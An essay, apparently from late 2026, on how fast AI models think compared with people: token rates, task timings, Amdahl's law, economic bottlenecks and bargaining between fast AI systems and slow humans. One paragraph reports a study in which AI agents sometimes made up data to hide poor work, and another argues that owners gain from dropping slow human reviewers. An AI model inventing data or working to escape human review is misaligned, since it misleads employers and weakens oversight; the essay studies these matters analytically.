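People do better on response time. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra takes about 2.5 seconds to begin its answer even at its lowest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The quickest model to respond in the firm's *Comparison of Models*, a very small one called Tiny Aya Global, starts in 0.19 seconds. Simple electronics are quicker still. Sandberg notes that an airbag's control unit decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, and that circuits could already do this in the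 early 1970s. That is about ten times faster than a driver reacts, but the task requires almost no thinking.

### How fast models write in late 2026

The standard versions of leading models write at nearly the speed Erdil calculated in January 2024. Artificial Analysis measures GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 62. Chips are much better than the A100 now, but developers seem to have used the improvement mostly to run more capable models for more customers.

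In 2026, AI companies also began to sell speed separately. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* connects this to AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, each waiting for the last, so delays add up. Anthropic introduced a mode 2.5 times faster than standard in February, and OpenAI introduced one 1.5 times faster in March. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs on Cerebras chips and writes up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times the standard rate. By October, an Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra was running on Nvidia processors at up to eight times its standard rate, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Climb to $237* (2026). From a base of 54 tokens a second, that would be about 430.

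*Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) estimates that a server with eight recent Nvidia chips can move data fast enough, in theory, to give one user of the open model GLM-5 about 3,000 tokens a second. In practice it is far slower, because the software runs as thousands of small programs and the chips lose time starting and stopping each one. A system called TileRT merges them into one program that runs continuously. It reached 340 tokens a second with long prompts and 494 with short ones, roughly twice the best earlier results.

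In one configuration that Shan and colleagues describe, raising the rate for each user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Each user gets text ten times faster, but the chip serves about 300 times fewer users at once. The tradeoff was much milder in AI Impacts' account, where one emulation at k = 100 displaced about a hundred at k = 1. An AI company with a fixed number of GPUs loses much of its throughput when it increases serial speed, which is a reason to reserve the fastest modes for urgent work.

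Some of the largest gains come from producing more than one token per forward pass. Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) reported that Xiaomi's model, which has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), passed 1,000 tokens a second on a standard eight-GPU server in June. According to Dr. Web's *1000 Tokens/s*, the model predicts several tokens at a time and stores many of its parameters with less precision, and access costs three times the normal price. Speeds are also still rising quickly on fixed hardware. A single session of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 596 to 848 tokens a second on the same type of Nvidia rack in about a month, according to EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026).

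The company Taalas has gone furthest towards the dedicated machine that the engineer described to Erdil. It builds a model's parameters into the circuits of a chip, so the chip never has to fetch them from separate memory. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, its founder Ljubisa Bajic reports 17,000 tokens a second for one user. At that rate a token takes 59 microseconds, less than Erdil allowed for a single efficient multiplication. But the model is Llama 3.1 8B, a small one from 2024, and Taalas lost some quality by compressing it. *Taalas HC1* gives a speed of about 2,000 tokens a second for the same model on Cerebras hardware. It also cites a simulation in which a set of Taalas chips runs a model more than 80 times larger at 12,000 tokens a second. Bajic planned to have a leading model on a second generation of chips by winter.

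| Person or system | Tokens per second | Compared with human speech |
|---|---|---|
| Average typist | about 1.2 | about a third |
| Speaker | 3.3 | 1 |
| Average reader | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 54 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, standard | 62 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to about 430 | 130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 225 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fast version | over 1,000 | 300 |
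| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 5,100 |

### Turning tokens into a speed factor

The last column is not k, because people don't think at the speed they talk, and users never see most of what a modern model writes. Reasoning models first work through a problem in hidden text. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 15,000 output tokens per task, including hidden text.

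Suppose an analyst needs an hour to research and write a 600-word memo (800 tokens). GPT-5.6 Sol writes 54 tokens a second in standard mode and 750 in Ultrafast. Suppose it produces 15,000 tokens in all, makes ten searches or other tool calls that take 15 seconds each, and gets the memo wrong the first time and has to start again.

| What the timing includes | Standard mode | Ultrafast mode |
|---|---|---|
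| The 800 visible tokens | 15 seconds, k ≈ 240 | 1 second, k ≈ 3,400 |
| All 15,000 tokens | 280 seconds, k ≈ 13 | 20 seconds, k ≈ 180 |
| Tokens and tool calls | 430 seconds, k ≈ 8 | 170 seconds, k ≈ 21 |
| A second full attempt as well | 860 seconds, k ≈ 4 | 340 seconds, k ≈ 11 |

The same model on the same job has a speed factor from 4 to 3,400, depending on the mode and on what the timing includes. When the model writes tokens 14 times faster, it finishes the memo only about 2.5 times faster, because the searches take as long as before. The last row doesn't include the time a person would take to notice that the first memo was wrong.

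Published timings often cover only the upper rows of such a table. The shortest time per task in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* is 0.6 minutes, for GPT-6 Luna, a small model, at low effort. The firm calculates this figure by dividing output tokens by output speed, so it excludes the time that outside tools take.

### People and AI systems on the same tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), an OpenAI study of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, is one of the broadest comparisons of human and AI work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and other experts compared the results without knowing which came from a person. In the subset used for the timing analysis, professionals took 404 minutes per task on average. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster, taking between four and five minutes.

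That ratio covers only the time the model spent producing its work. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a professional let the model try first, reviewed the result and redid the task when it was not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's time, H is the professional's time, R is the time to review the model's work (about 109 minutes), and w is the share of the model's work that was at least as good as the expert's (about 39% for GPT-5). The expected time is about 360 minutes, so the ninety-fold speed advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.12. If the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the factor rises to about 1.4. Even a model that never failed would make the professional only about 3.6 times faster if somebody still spent 109 minutes checking each result.

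GPT-5's successors changed both numbers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that the model matched or beat experts on 71% of GDPval tasks while working more than 11 times faster. The raw speed advantage had apparently fallen from 90 to little more than 11, as one would expect if better work takes longer. Yet with the same review time, the formula gives an overall speedup factor of about 1.5, up from 1.12, because people have to redo less of the model's work.

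In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and AI agents doing the same jobs in data analysis, engineering, writing and design. The agents took 88% less time, making them about eight and a half times faster. But they did worse work, and sometimes made up data to hide it. Some of the time they saved therefore came from not doing the job properly, and an employer who discovered the invented data a week later would have lost more time than the agent had saved.

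Time per task has kept falling as models have improved. OSWorld 2.0 is a test in which models operate ordinary computer programs. In simulated timings that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks at about 40 minutes each, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes each. Both write about 54 tokens a second in standard mode, so Astra probably saved time by needing fewer steps or less text. If each failed task is retried with the same chance of success, the average time per completed task rises to 55 minutes for Astra and 114 for Sol.

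Astra's forty minutes is slow compared with the speeds in the token table. Its k would be 3 on a job that takes a person two hours, and 1 on a job that takes 40 minutes. A person could read what it was doing, think it over and still step in before the end. They couldn't do that with a single answer in Ultrafast mode, which produces 15,000 tokens in 20 seconds that would take 47 minutes to read.

### How much faster machines could get

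Present speeds are far from any hard limit. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the writer Gwern Branwen starts from a model that finished a small programming task in 1.5 seconds on Cerebras hardware, at 1,500 tokens a second, and lists ways to cut the delay:

- The model can write less, in a programming language designed to need few tokens and with shorter hidden reasoning, or with the reasoning trained into a few forward passes.
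- It can do less work per token, with fewer layers, coarser numbers and an early exit when the answer is easy.
- It can prepare replies to the user's most likely answers while it waits for the real one.
- Engineers can run chips at higher clock speeds with stronger cooling, wire a model into a chip, merge its layers into one tangle of logic gates, or compute with light.

Branwen would not be surprised if these changes together cut the task to about 10 milliseconds. A program could then be written in less time than a message takes to cross the internet and return. This is a guess, and the savings may not multiply, because several of the changes make the model worse. To compensate, he suggests running ten fast, weaker copies in parallel and keeping the best result, which works where something can quickly tell good results from bad ones. Two of the techniques have already been implemented: Taalas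 has hardwired a small model, and Xiaomi's fast mode uses less precise numbers for many of its parameters. Branwen doubts that anyone would often need a complicated program in milliseconds.

Sandberg looked at the physical limits on switching speed that apply to any computer design. Semiconductor and optical devices can switch in about a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. Above roughly 10¹⁵ switches a second, the energy involved exceeds that of chemical bonds, and ordinary matter starts to break up. He estimated that computers in 2018 switched about 100,000 times more slowly than this limit.

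The speed of light is a tighter constraint on anything as large as a mind. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and 300 nanometres in a femtosecond, a millionth of that time. Parts that must exchange results within one step can't be farther apart than light travels in that step, so a very fast computer has to be very small, which limits how much it can store. At one bit per atom, a sphere of diamond with a radius of 300 nanometres stores some 20 billion bits, roughly the size of a small language model.

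The same reasoning limits how large a machine could be at each speed factor in the thought experiments. If a brain takes a thousand steps a second, light travels 300 kilometres during each one. A machine that took the same steps at k = 1,000 could be up to 300 metres across, about the size of a large data centre. At k = 1 million it would have to fit within 30 centimetres, and at k = 10 million within 3 centimetres, while still getting rid of its heat. These sizes assume that every part needs information from every other part at every step. A mind whose parts worked mostly on their own could be larger, but it would be more like a group of colleagues than a single fast thinker.

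Better engineering can do little to reduce delays caused by distance, because signals already travel at close to the speed of light. Sandberg puts their speed in optical fibre at about 70% of it. A message from London to Sydney and back, over about 17,000 kilometres each way, takes at least 0.16 seconds. A person hardly notices this delay, but a mind in London at k = 1 million would experience it as nearly two days.

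## What faster thinking gains when other steps stay slow

A mind in London that waits two subjective days for a reply from Sydney can use that time to think. The gain depends on how much the extra thought improves its decisions and how much of its work is thinking.

### What extra thinking time buys

Chess offers unusually clean evidence because players do little but think between moves, and the Elo rating system measures their strength. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64% (counting a draw as half a win), and one rated 200 points above about 76%.

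In *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2018) estimated chess players' strength from the quality of their moves, as judged by strong chess programs. When players had about a quarter of the standard time, their estimated strength fell by 200 to 210 points. A quarter of the time is two halvings, so each doubling of thinking time is worth roughly 100 points to a person. Individuals vary a good deal. Magnus Carlsen seemed to play better in the fast tiebreak of the 2018 world championship than in the slow games before it, although that estimate is based on so few moves that its margin of error is 190 points either way.

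Programs gain less from extra thinking time the more they already have. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess program by having it play against itself, then tested it with different numbers of searches per move. In each search, the program follows one line of play and evaluates the position it reaches.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above | Gain per doubling |
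|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,456 | | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

The program rated 1,658 without search, so the first hundred searches added about 800 points. The returns look steadier over the history of computer chess. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found that, between 1957 and 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. But programmers also improved their methods during those six decades, and better methods make better use of extra computing power.

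Extra thinking time helps less when a player lacks information. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, so more thought can help them guess where a hidden piece is but can't reveal it. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports matches of 10,000 games between two copies of a program called Obscuro, one of which had twice as long per move. The copy with more time scored 56.4% with an eighth of a second against a sixteenth, an advantage of about 45 Elo points. With 16 seconds against 8, it scored 52.3%, an advantage of about 16 points.

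These results suggest very different chances for a slow player facing an equally skilled fast one. A thousandfold increase in searches raised the rating of Braun's program by 795 points, which would leave the slower copy with an expected score of about 1%. Obscuro's gains add up to about 240 rating points for a 256-fold increase in time, which would leave its slower copy with about 20%.

Language models also gain from thinking longer. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it reported that accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose by roughly the same amount each time the computing spent on reasoning grew by the same factor. But Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned, including simple counting questions padded with distracting details.

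The value of speed can also depend on whether a result arrives before something else happens, which smooth curves like these don't show. Sandberg gives the example of Japan's earthquake warning system, which can stop trains before the shaking reaches them. Similarly, a forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes a week to compute. Once a system is fast enough, more speed may add little. A driver who gets a route in a few seconds hardly benefits from getting it in a microsecond.

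### Why more copies can't always replace a faster mind

How far extra minds can replace a faster one depends on what Sandberg calls the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps in a problem. If a problem takes T hours of work in total and C hours along its critical path, then n workers at speed factor k need at least

max(C, T/n) ÷ k

hours to finish. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours of thinking, of which 100 form a single chain. Ten people could finish in 100 hours at best, and a million people could do no better. One mind at k = 1,000 could finish in an hour.

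Chess programs show how much worse a group can do than a single faster thinker, even on work that divides fairly well. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023) includes tests of Stockfish, a leading program, at about ten seconds per game. Eight processor threads working together beat one thread by 327 Elo points when both sides had the same time. When the single thread had eight times as long, it beat the eight by 66 points. The group therefore got about 83% of the Elo gain of a single thread running eight times faster. It fell short partly because parallel searches don't wait for one another's results, so some explore lines that a later search would have skipped.

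Running many copies and keeping the best result, as Branwen suggested, worked well on the competition problems OpenAI used to test o1. The model solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised that to 83%, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 raised it to 93%. A thousand attempts at an essay or a business plan would help less, because somebody would have to work out which was best.

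A critical path can also get shorter. Sandberg points out that people often reformulate a problem, approximate it or "cheat" on the cases that matter. Circuit designers, for example, rely on programs that solve large logic puzzles. Nobody knows an efficient method for all such puzzles, but the programs only have to work on the ones that come up in practice. A slow party with a good shortcut can therefore finish before a fast party without one.

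### Amdahl's law

Most projects also contain steps that faster thinking doesn't shorten, like the searches for the analyst's memo. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall effect:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If a share p of a task's original time goes to steps that become k times faster, then at k = 1,000 the whole task becomes about 9.9 times faster when p is 90% and about 91 times faster when p is 99%. An infinitely fast mind would raise these figures only to 10 and 100.

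Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 5 of which a person spends reviewing the work. An AI system takes over the other 95 hours.

| Speed factor | Total time | Share of the time spent on review |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 100 hours | 5% |
| k = 10 | 14.5 hours | 34% |
| k = 100 | 5.95 hours | 84% |
| k = 1,000 | 5.1 hours | 98% |
| k = 1 million | 5.0 hours | almost 100% |

The review takes the same amount of time in every row, but it grows from a small share of the total time to nearly all of it. Raising k from 1,000 to 1 million saves less than six minutes, while halving the review time saves two and a half hours.

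Amdahl's law applies to a fixed job, but people usually change a job when part of it becomes much faster. The owner could keep the 100-hour schedule and have a system at k = 1,000 do 95,000 hours' worth of thinking. That might be worthwhile for designing a bridge but would be pointless for filling in a form. The reviewer would still have only five hours to check the equivalent of 47 years of full-time work.

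### The dispute over "thinkism"

In a 2008 essay, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, used the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He argued that no mind could discover how the human body ages just by reading and thinking about everything already published, because some of the necessary facts aren't there. Finding them requires experiments on cells, animals and people, which can't go faster than the biological processes they study.

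Amodei accepted much of this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about what powerful AI could achieve if all goes well. He asked what limits the returns to intelligence, and listed five things:

- The outside world has its own pace. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and equipment and people take time to respond.
- The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists have many theories but limited data from accelerators.
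- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Much of the list concerns the limits of thinking in general, because missing data and chaos would hold back a brilliant slow mind as well as a fast one.

Amodei nevertheless expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, a roughly tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, steps that can't get faster could then take up at most a tenth of the original time. Clinical trials alone take up much more than a tenth of the development time for most drugs. The forecast therefore requires AI systems to change how biologists work as well as to think quickly. Amodei did expect this, because he thought the other constraints would severely limit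 progress at first but that intelligence would gradually be used to get around them.

Sandberg describes two physical obstacles that get worse as a mind gets faster. The first is that faster sensor readings are dimmer and noisier. Light arrives as separate photons, so a shorter reading collects fewer of them and random variation matters more. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons per reading can measure brightness to within about 1%, but if it takes readings 10,000 times as often, it gets about one photon each time, which is almost useless. A fast mind can always act before the evidence arrives, but it will make more mistakes. The second obstacle is that machinery is slow relative to a fast mind, because commands take time to reach a motor and large machines generally respond more slowly than small ones. Fast computing therefore suits small devices with strong signals better than large ones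 that depend on faint, uncertain evidence.

One reply to Kelly is that better thinking reduces the number of experiments needed. Suppose each trial of a treatment takes a year and one treatment in ten works. Researchers testing one at a time need ten years on average to find one that works. If careful analysis beforehand raises the success rate to one in two, they need two years on average. This works only if the evidence already collected contains clues that people have missed, as it did for the code-breakers in *That Alien Message*.

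Researchers can also do many experiments at once. Suppose an engineer wants to find the one faulty part among 1,024, and each test takes a day. If each test rules out half the remaining parts, the engineer finds the fault in ten days. Testing every part separately on the same day takes only one day but requires about a hundred times as many tests. A slow laboratory with a large budget could do this too, so most of the gain comes from having more equipment, although a fast mind could more easily plan a thousand tests and interpret the results.

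Simulation can replace some experiments, and engineers already test chips and aircraft this way. But Kelly argues that a simulation runs faster than reality only because it leaves things out, and somebody still has to check that the omissions don't matter. This is hard to check for human cells, which biologists only partly understand, and much easier for electronic circuits.

The charge of thinkism is weakest in fields such as software and mathematics, where computers can check much of the work. Even there, some checking takes calendar time. As Sandberg notes, how long it takes to find a bug depends on how often it causes a failure. Internal faults in a fast program soon show up, but a fault that appears only when a customer closes the accounts in December may stay hidden until then, unless many testers look for it.

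Slow steps also hold back progress more than they protect against harm. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back everything else. He argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, because damaging a single link can do great harm. A vaccine developer needs every step in a long series to succeed, including the slow ones, while someone attacking a financial system, one of Jones's examples, may need only one safeguard to fail.

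### What happens to the people who are the bottleneck

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which every task is a weak link. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by

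(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5, this matches Amdahl's law with infinite k. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at a third of the economy. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by just under 20% at their preferred σ of 0.3, 50% at 0.5, and more than 200% at 0.75.

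One argument for a low σ is that the share of business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. But the formula leaves everyone who used to do the automated tasks idle. If the resources freed from cognitive work could all move to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, output would rise by a further half.

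When machines speed up only some steps of production, a larger share of spending goes to the steps that stay slow. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) gives the example of corn, which harvesting machines have made so cheap that farmers sell it for about 10 cents a pound. A pound of corn chips costs $4, largely because people still drive the trucks, repair them and stock the shelves. By this reasoning, workers do best if machines far outperform them at some tasks and can't do others at all. A machine that is only slightly better than a person takes the job without making the product much cheaper.

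How much people gain in the long run depends on whether machines ever take over the last few tasks. In simulations by Jones and Tonetti, workers eventually receive all income if 3% of tasks always need people, while owners of capital eventually receive all of it if machines can do every task. In the simulation that continues the historical pattern of US business, economic growth is nearly the same in both cases for the next 75 years. In a version where the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These results depend on estimates of past automation that came from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement the two economists call "heroic".

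Others expect human scarcity to end sooner. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of the Jones scenarios it discusses, because its author expects earlier automation. Workers' pay can also rise while their share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's falling share of income accounted for 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. People could therefore grow richer while the economy depended on them less, like the retired humans in Hanson's world of emulated minds.

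Scarcity makes a slow person valuable, but it also increases the gain from working without one. In the 100-hour project, dropping the review raises output by about 5% at k = 1. At k = 1,000, it cuts the time per project from 5.1 hours to under six minutes, so the system can finish about 54 times as many projects, even though the reviewer is as fast and as good at the job as before. Sandberg observes that the slowest participant sets the pace of any interaction, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mostly with one another rather than with people. Organisations already sideline colleagues who are slow to respond, and engineers design systems to make few requests to slow components.

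Some evidence suggests that employers target scarce workers for replacement, although it concerns pay rather than slowness. Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, describes research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on US automation between 1980 and 2016. They found that firms often automated the jobs of people who earned more than comparable workers elsewhere, even where this did little for productivity. They estimate that this targeting cancelled 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation. If extra pay gives firms such a strong motive to automate, people who become expensive because they are bottlenecks should expect firms to try to automate their jobs too.

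Suppose each project is worth $100,000, another is always waiting, and the owner wants to earn as much as possible per hour. Ignoring wages, the owner would keep the reviewer only if the share of a project's value that the review saves, by catching mistakes, is larger than the share of the project's time it takes. The review would have to save more than $5,000 per project at k = 1, and more than $98,000 at k = 1,000.

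The owner could also hire more reviewers. At k = 1,000, about 53 reviewers working in parallel could keep up with the system if the projects are independent, which is how a bottleneck raises demand for people. But if each project builds on the last, 53 reviewers are no faster than one, and the $98,000 threshold still applies.

People are most likely to gain from being the bottleneck when many of them can work in parallel, when machines can't do the work at all, or when the owner would lose nearly everything from a missed mistake. A hospital with instant diagnoses still needs nurses, and may need more of them if it treats more patients. The owner has most reason to remove people when they hold up a long chain of decisions, when an automated check catches nearly as many mistakes, or when someone else bears the losses from the mistakes it misses. A law requiring human review can keep the reviewer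 in place, but the owner will be just as eager to shorten the review.

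## Bargaining between fast and slow parties

A reviewer whom the owner of a fast system can't do without can ask for something in return. How much she gets depends on what each side loses by holding out, and a difference in speed can change that. Economists often start from Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining. Dutta (2023) describes it as one of the models usually at the core of theories in which negotiations unfold over time, and Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) give detailed proofs in *Bargaining and markets*.

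### Taking turns to make offers

Two parties, A and B, have to divide something worth 1. A proposes a split, which B can accept or reject. If B rejects it, B makes a counteroffer, and they take turns for as long as they like. Both would rather have a given share sooner than later. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows that under fairly mild conditions this game has only one outcome, provided that neither side believes threats the other would not want to carry out. B accepts A's first offer, which reflects what each of them would lose by refusing.

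In the basic model both sides take equally long to reply, but a small change gives them different speeds. Let r be the rate at which a party discounts delayed gains, and D the time that party takes to make a counteroffer. A gain that arrives after the delay keeps a fraction v = e^(−r·D) of its value. The split follows in four steps:

1. Let x be the share A asks for when A proposes, and y the share B asks for when B proposes.
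2. If B rejects A's offer, B can get y after a delay of D_B. A therefore has to leave B a share worth as much now: 1 − x = v_B·y.
3. By the same reasoning, B has to leave A enough: 1 − y = v_A·x.
4. Solving the two equations gives x = (1 − v_B) / (1 − v_A·v_B).

When the delays are short, 1 − v is close to r·D, so

A's share ≈ r_B·D_B / (r_A·D_A + r_B·D_B)

A party that turns down an offer and prepares its own loses a fraction r·D of what it hopes to get. The party that loses the smaller fraction gets the larger share.

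Suppose a shop owner and a supplier's AI system can gain a total of $1 million from a contract. She needs a day to prepare a counteroffer, while the system, which is 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000), needs 86 seconds. If both discount future money at 5% per calendar year, a day's delay reduces the value of the full $1 million by $137, and an 86-second delay reduces it by 14 cents. The system gets 1,000/1,001 of the gain, or about 99.9%, and she gets about $1,000.

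In the formula, a delay costing $137 can decide who gets a million dollars because the result depends only on the ratio of the two sides' costs, however small both are. The formula also assumes that each side would follow the same reasoning through any number of rounds. Binmore and colleagues point out that if a dollar can be split only into whole cents, and waiting a round costs each side less than a cent, any division can be an equilibrium. The same would be true of the shop owner and the system if they negotiated in steps of $1,000, because waiting a round would cost each of them less than that. Binmore and colleagues think that delays usually matter more than rounding. But faster replies make each delay cost less, so rounding, custom and a sense of fairness can have more influence on the outcome.

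### Which clock makes waiting costly

The 99.9% figure also depends on the system being as patient per day as she is. If it discounts at 5% per subjective year instead, its rate per calendar year is a thousand times hers, while its delay is a thousandth of hers. These cancel whatever the speed factor, so r·D is the same for both and each gets half.

Even parties that don't discount the future can lose by waiting if the talks might break down, as in another version of the model that Binmore and colleagues describe. If a rival might turn up at any time, the risk grows with calendar time, so the slower party faces more of it with each counteroffer. If the danger is that someone walks out in anger after a refusal, each refusal carries the same risk however quickly it comes.

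| What makes refusal costly | Fast party's share at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Both discount by the calendar, at the same rate | 99.9% |
| The fast party discounts by its own subjective time | 50% |
| Talks may break down at any moment on the calendar | 99.9% |
| Each refused offer carries the same risk of breakdown | 50% |

Combining the causes can undo the protection a slow party gets from a fast party's impatience. If the system discounts by subjective time, but outside events also end such talks once a week on average, the system's share returns to 99.8%.

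Subjective discounting is less plausible for a system that can borrow. At k = 1,000 and 5% per subjective year, a gain loses half its value in about five calendar days. A system that impatient would accept $500,000 now instead of $1 million in five days, and a bank could profit greatly by lending to it at a lower rate. Once it can borrow at the bank's rate, it has no reason to make such concessions to the shop owner. A system that negotiates for a company would also normally use the company's discount rate, which follows the calendar. The even split therefore requires a fast party with its own time preferences and no access to credit.

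Patience does seem to affect real bargains. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) let people exchange offers quickly but delayed payment by a week or a month for each round of disagreement. They randomly gave some participants more reason to be patient than others, and found that patience was a significant source of bargaining power. The design separates patience from speed, since everyone could reply at about the same pace. The result therefore supports the part of the formula containing r but doesn't test the part containing D.

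A fast system can be at a disadvantage in bargaining if it is expensive to keep waiting. Binmore and colleagues report that when each side pays a fixed cost for every round without a deal, the side with the lower cost gets everything or nearly everything. Suppose the two sides meet once a week, and each week without a deal costs the system's owner $10,000 in hardware rental and the person $2,000 in time. The person should then do very well. The owner can avoid this by switching the system off between meetings or giving it other work.

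A good alternative protects a slow party better than any of these details. In the standard model, an outside offer matters only if it is worth more than the party would get without it. The party then gets the value of that offer, and the other side gets the rest. A shop owner who could gain $400,000 by dealing with another supplier gets $400,000 whether k is 1,000 or 1 million.

This protection depends on when a party can leave. In face-to-face bargaining, a party that wants to leave usually has to hear one more offer first. Binmore and colleagues cite work by Avner Shaked on markets where people make binding deals quickly by telephone and can hang up as soon as the other side refuses. A caller can then present an offer as final, and the other side believes it in some of the model's equilibria but not in others. A fast system could make far more of its dealings work this way.

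### When slowness helps

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about conflict, described bargaining as a struggle to commit to favourable positions. If one side can show that it cannot accept less than 80%, the other does best to take 20%. Schelling emphasised that real commitments are hard to make, because the other side knows that people change their minds. Binmore and colleagues define a commitment as an action that limits someone's later choices in a way they cannot revise.

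Being slow can meet that definition. Suppose a port manager and a shipping company's AI system must agree on a contract by noon. She needs a minute to read and accept an offer, and the system needs a fraction of a second. She can't accept an offer sent after 11:59, but the system can accept one she sends a few seconds before noon. She can therefore make the last offer that either side can accept, and the system gains by accepting it if it is better than no deal. Her slowness doesn't put her at a disadvantage if she writes the offer that morning.

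The trick works only if the system knows that she can't reply faster and that she has no software to accept offers for her. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (Wittbrodt, 2025) reaches a related result with a model in which one party loses track of the date. Someone who doesn't know that the deadline is close may reasonably reject a final offer, so the other side has to concede something to save the deal. Wittbrodt's bargainer is confused about time rather than slow, but in both cases the person is in a stronger position because of something they can't do.

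A fast party can try to copy the port manager, since it can always wait even though a slow party can't speed up. It could stop reading messages at 11:58, which would make its last offer final. But it has to prove that it has really stopped reading, and this is hard to prove for a system that can resume in a millisecond.

Speed is more useful for committing first. At k = 1,000, a system does nearly 17 minutes of thinking in one second. If an opportunity arises unexpectedly, the system could work out a demand, bind itself to it and announce it before a person has finished reading the news. The person then has to accept what is left or get nothing. The advantage is much smaller if people can foresee the negotiation, because they can commit beforehand. A union can vote on the lowest wage its negotiators may accept, and a legislature can ban certain contracts years before anyone proposes one.

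The announcement also has to reach the other side in time. If the system commits itself to 80% while the person is signing an irrevocable demand for 60%, both will get nothing. Binmore and colleagues describe a model by Vincent Crawford in which backing down carries a penalty, but neither side knows how large it will be when making its demand. Deadlock can occur in this model, and a larger penalty doesn't necessarily make it rarer. A speed gap could increase the danger, since a fast party can commit many times during the hour it takes a slow one to learn of the first commitment.

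Delay can also carry information. According to *Strategic delay in bargaining*, a seller who values an item highly loses little by waiting, while one who values it less gains more from a sale and is less willing to wait. A long wait can therefore convince a buyer that the seller has a strong position. A person who takes a day to answer may just be busy, but it is easier to tell that a day's delay is deliberate when it comes from a system that could have answered in a second. A fast party may therefore find it easier to send this signal, if it really loses something by waiting.

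### The Red King effect

Biologists have found a case where the slower side can win without any strategy. In a mutualism, two species benefit from their relationship, as a coral and the algae living inside it do, but they still have to divide the benefit. In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, Gao, Li and Wang (2015) contrast two hypotheses about how they do so. The species that evolves faster gets the larger share under the Red Queen effect, while the slower one gets it under the Red King effect, which Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann proposed in 2003.

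A small example shows how either can happen. Suppose members of each species are either generous or selfish. When a selfish member meets a generous one, the selfish one gets 2 and the generous one gets 1. Two generous members get 1.5 each, and two selfish ones get nothing. A selfish member then does better than a generous one only if more than two-thirds of the other species is generous.

- If half of each species is generous at the start, generosity pays in both. The fast species becomes mostly generous while the slow one has hardly changed. At that point selfishness begins to pay in the slow species, which ends up with the larger share.
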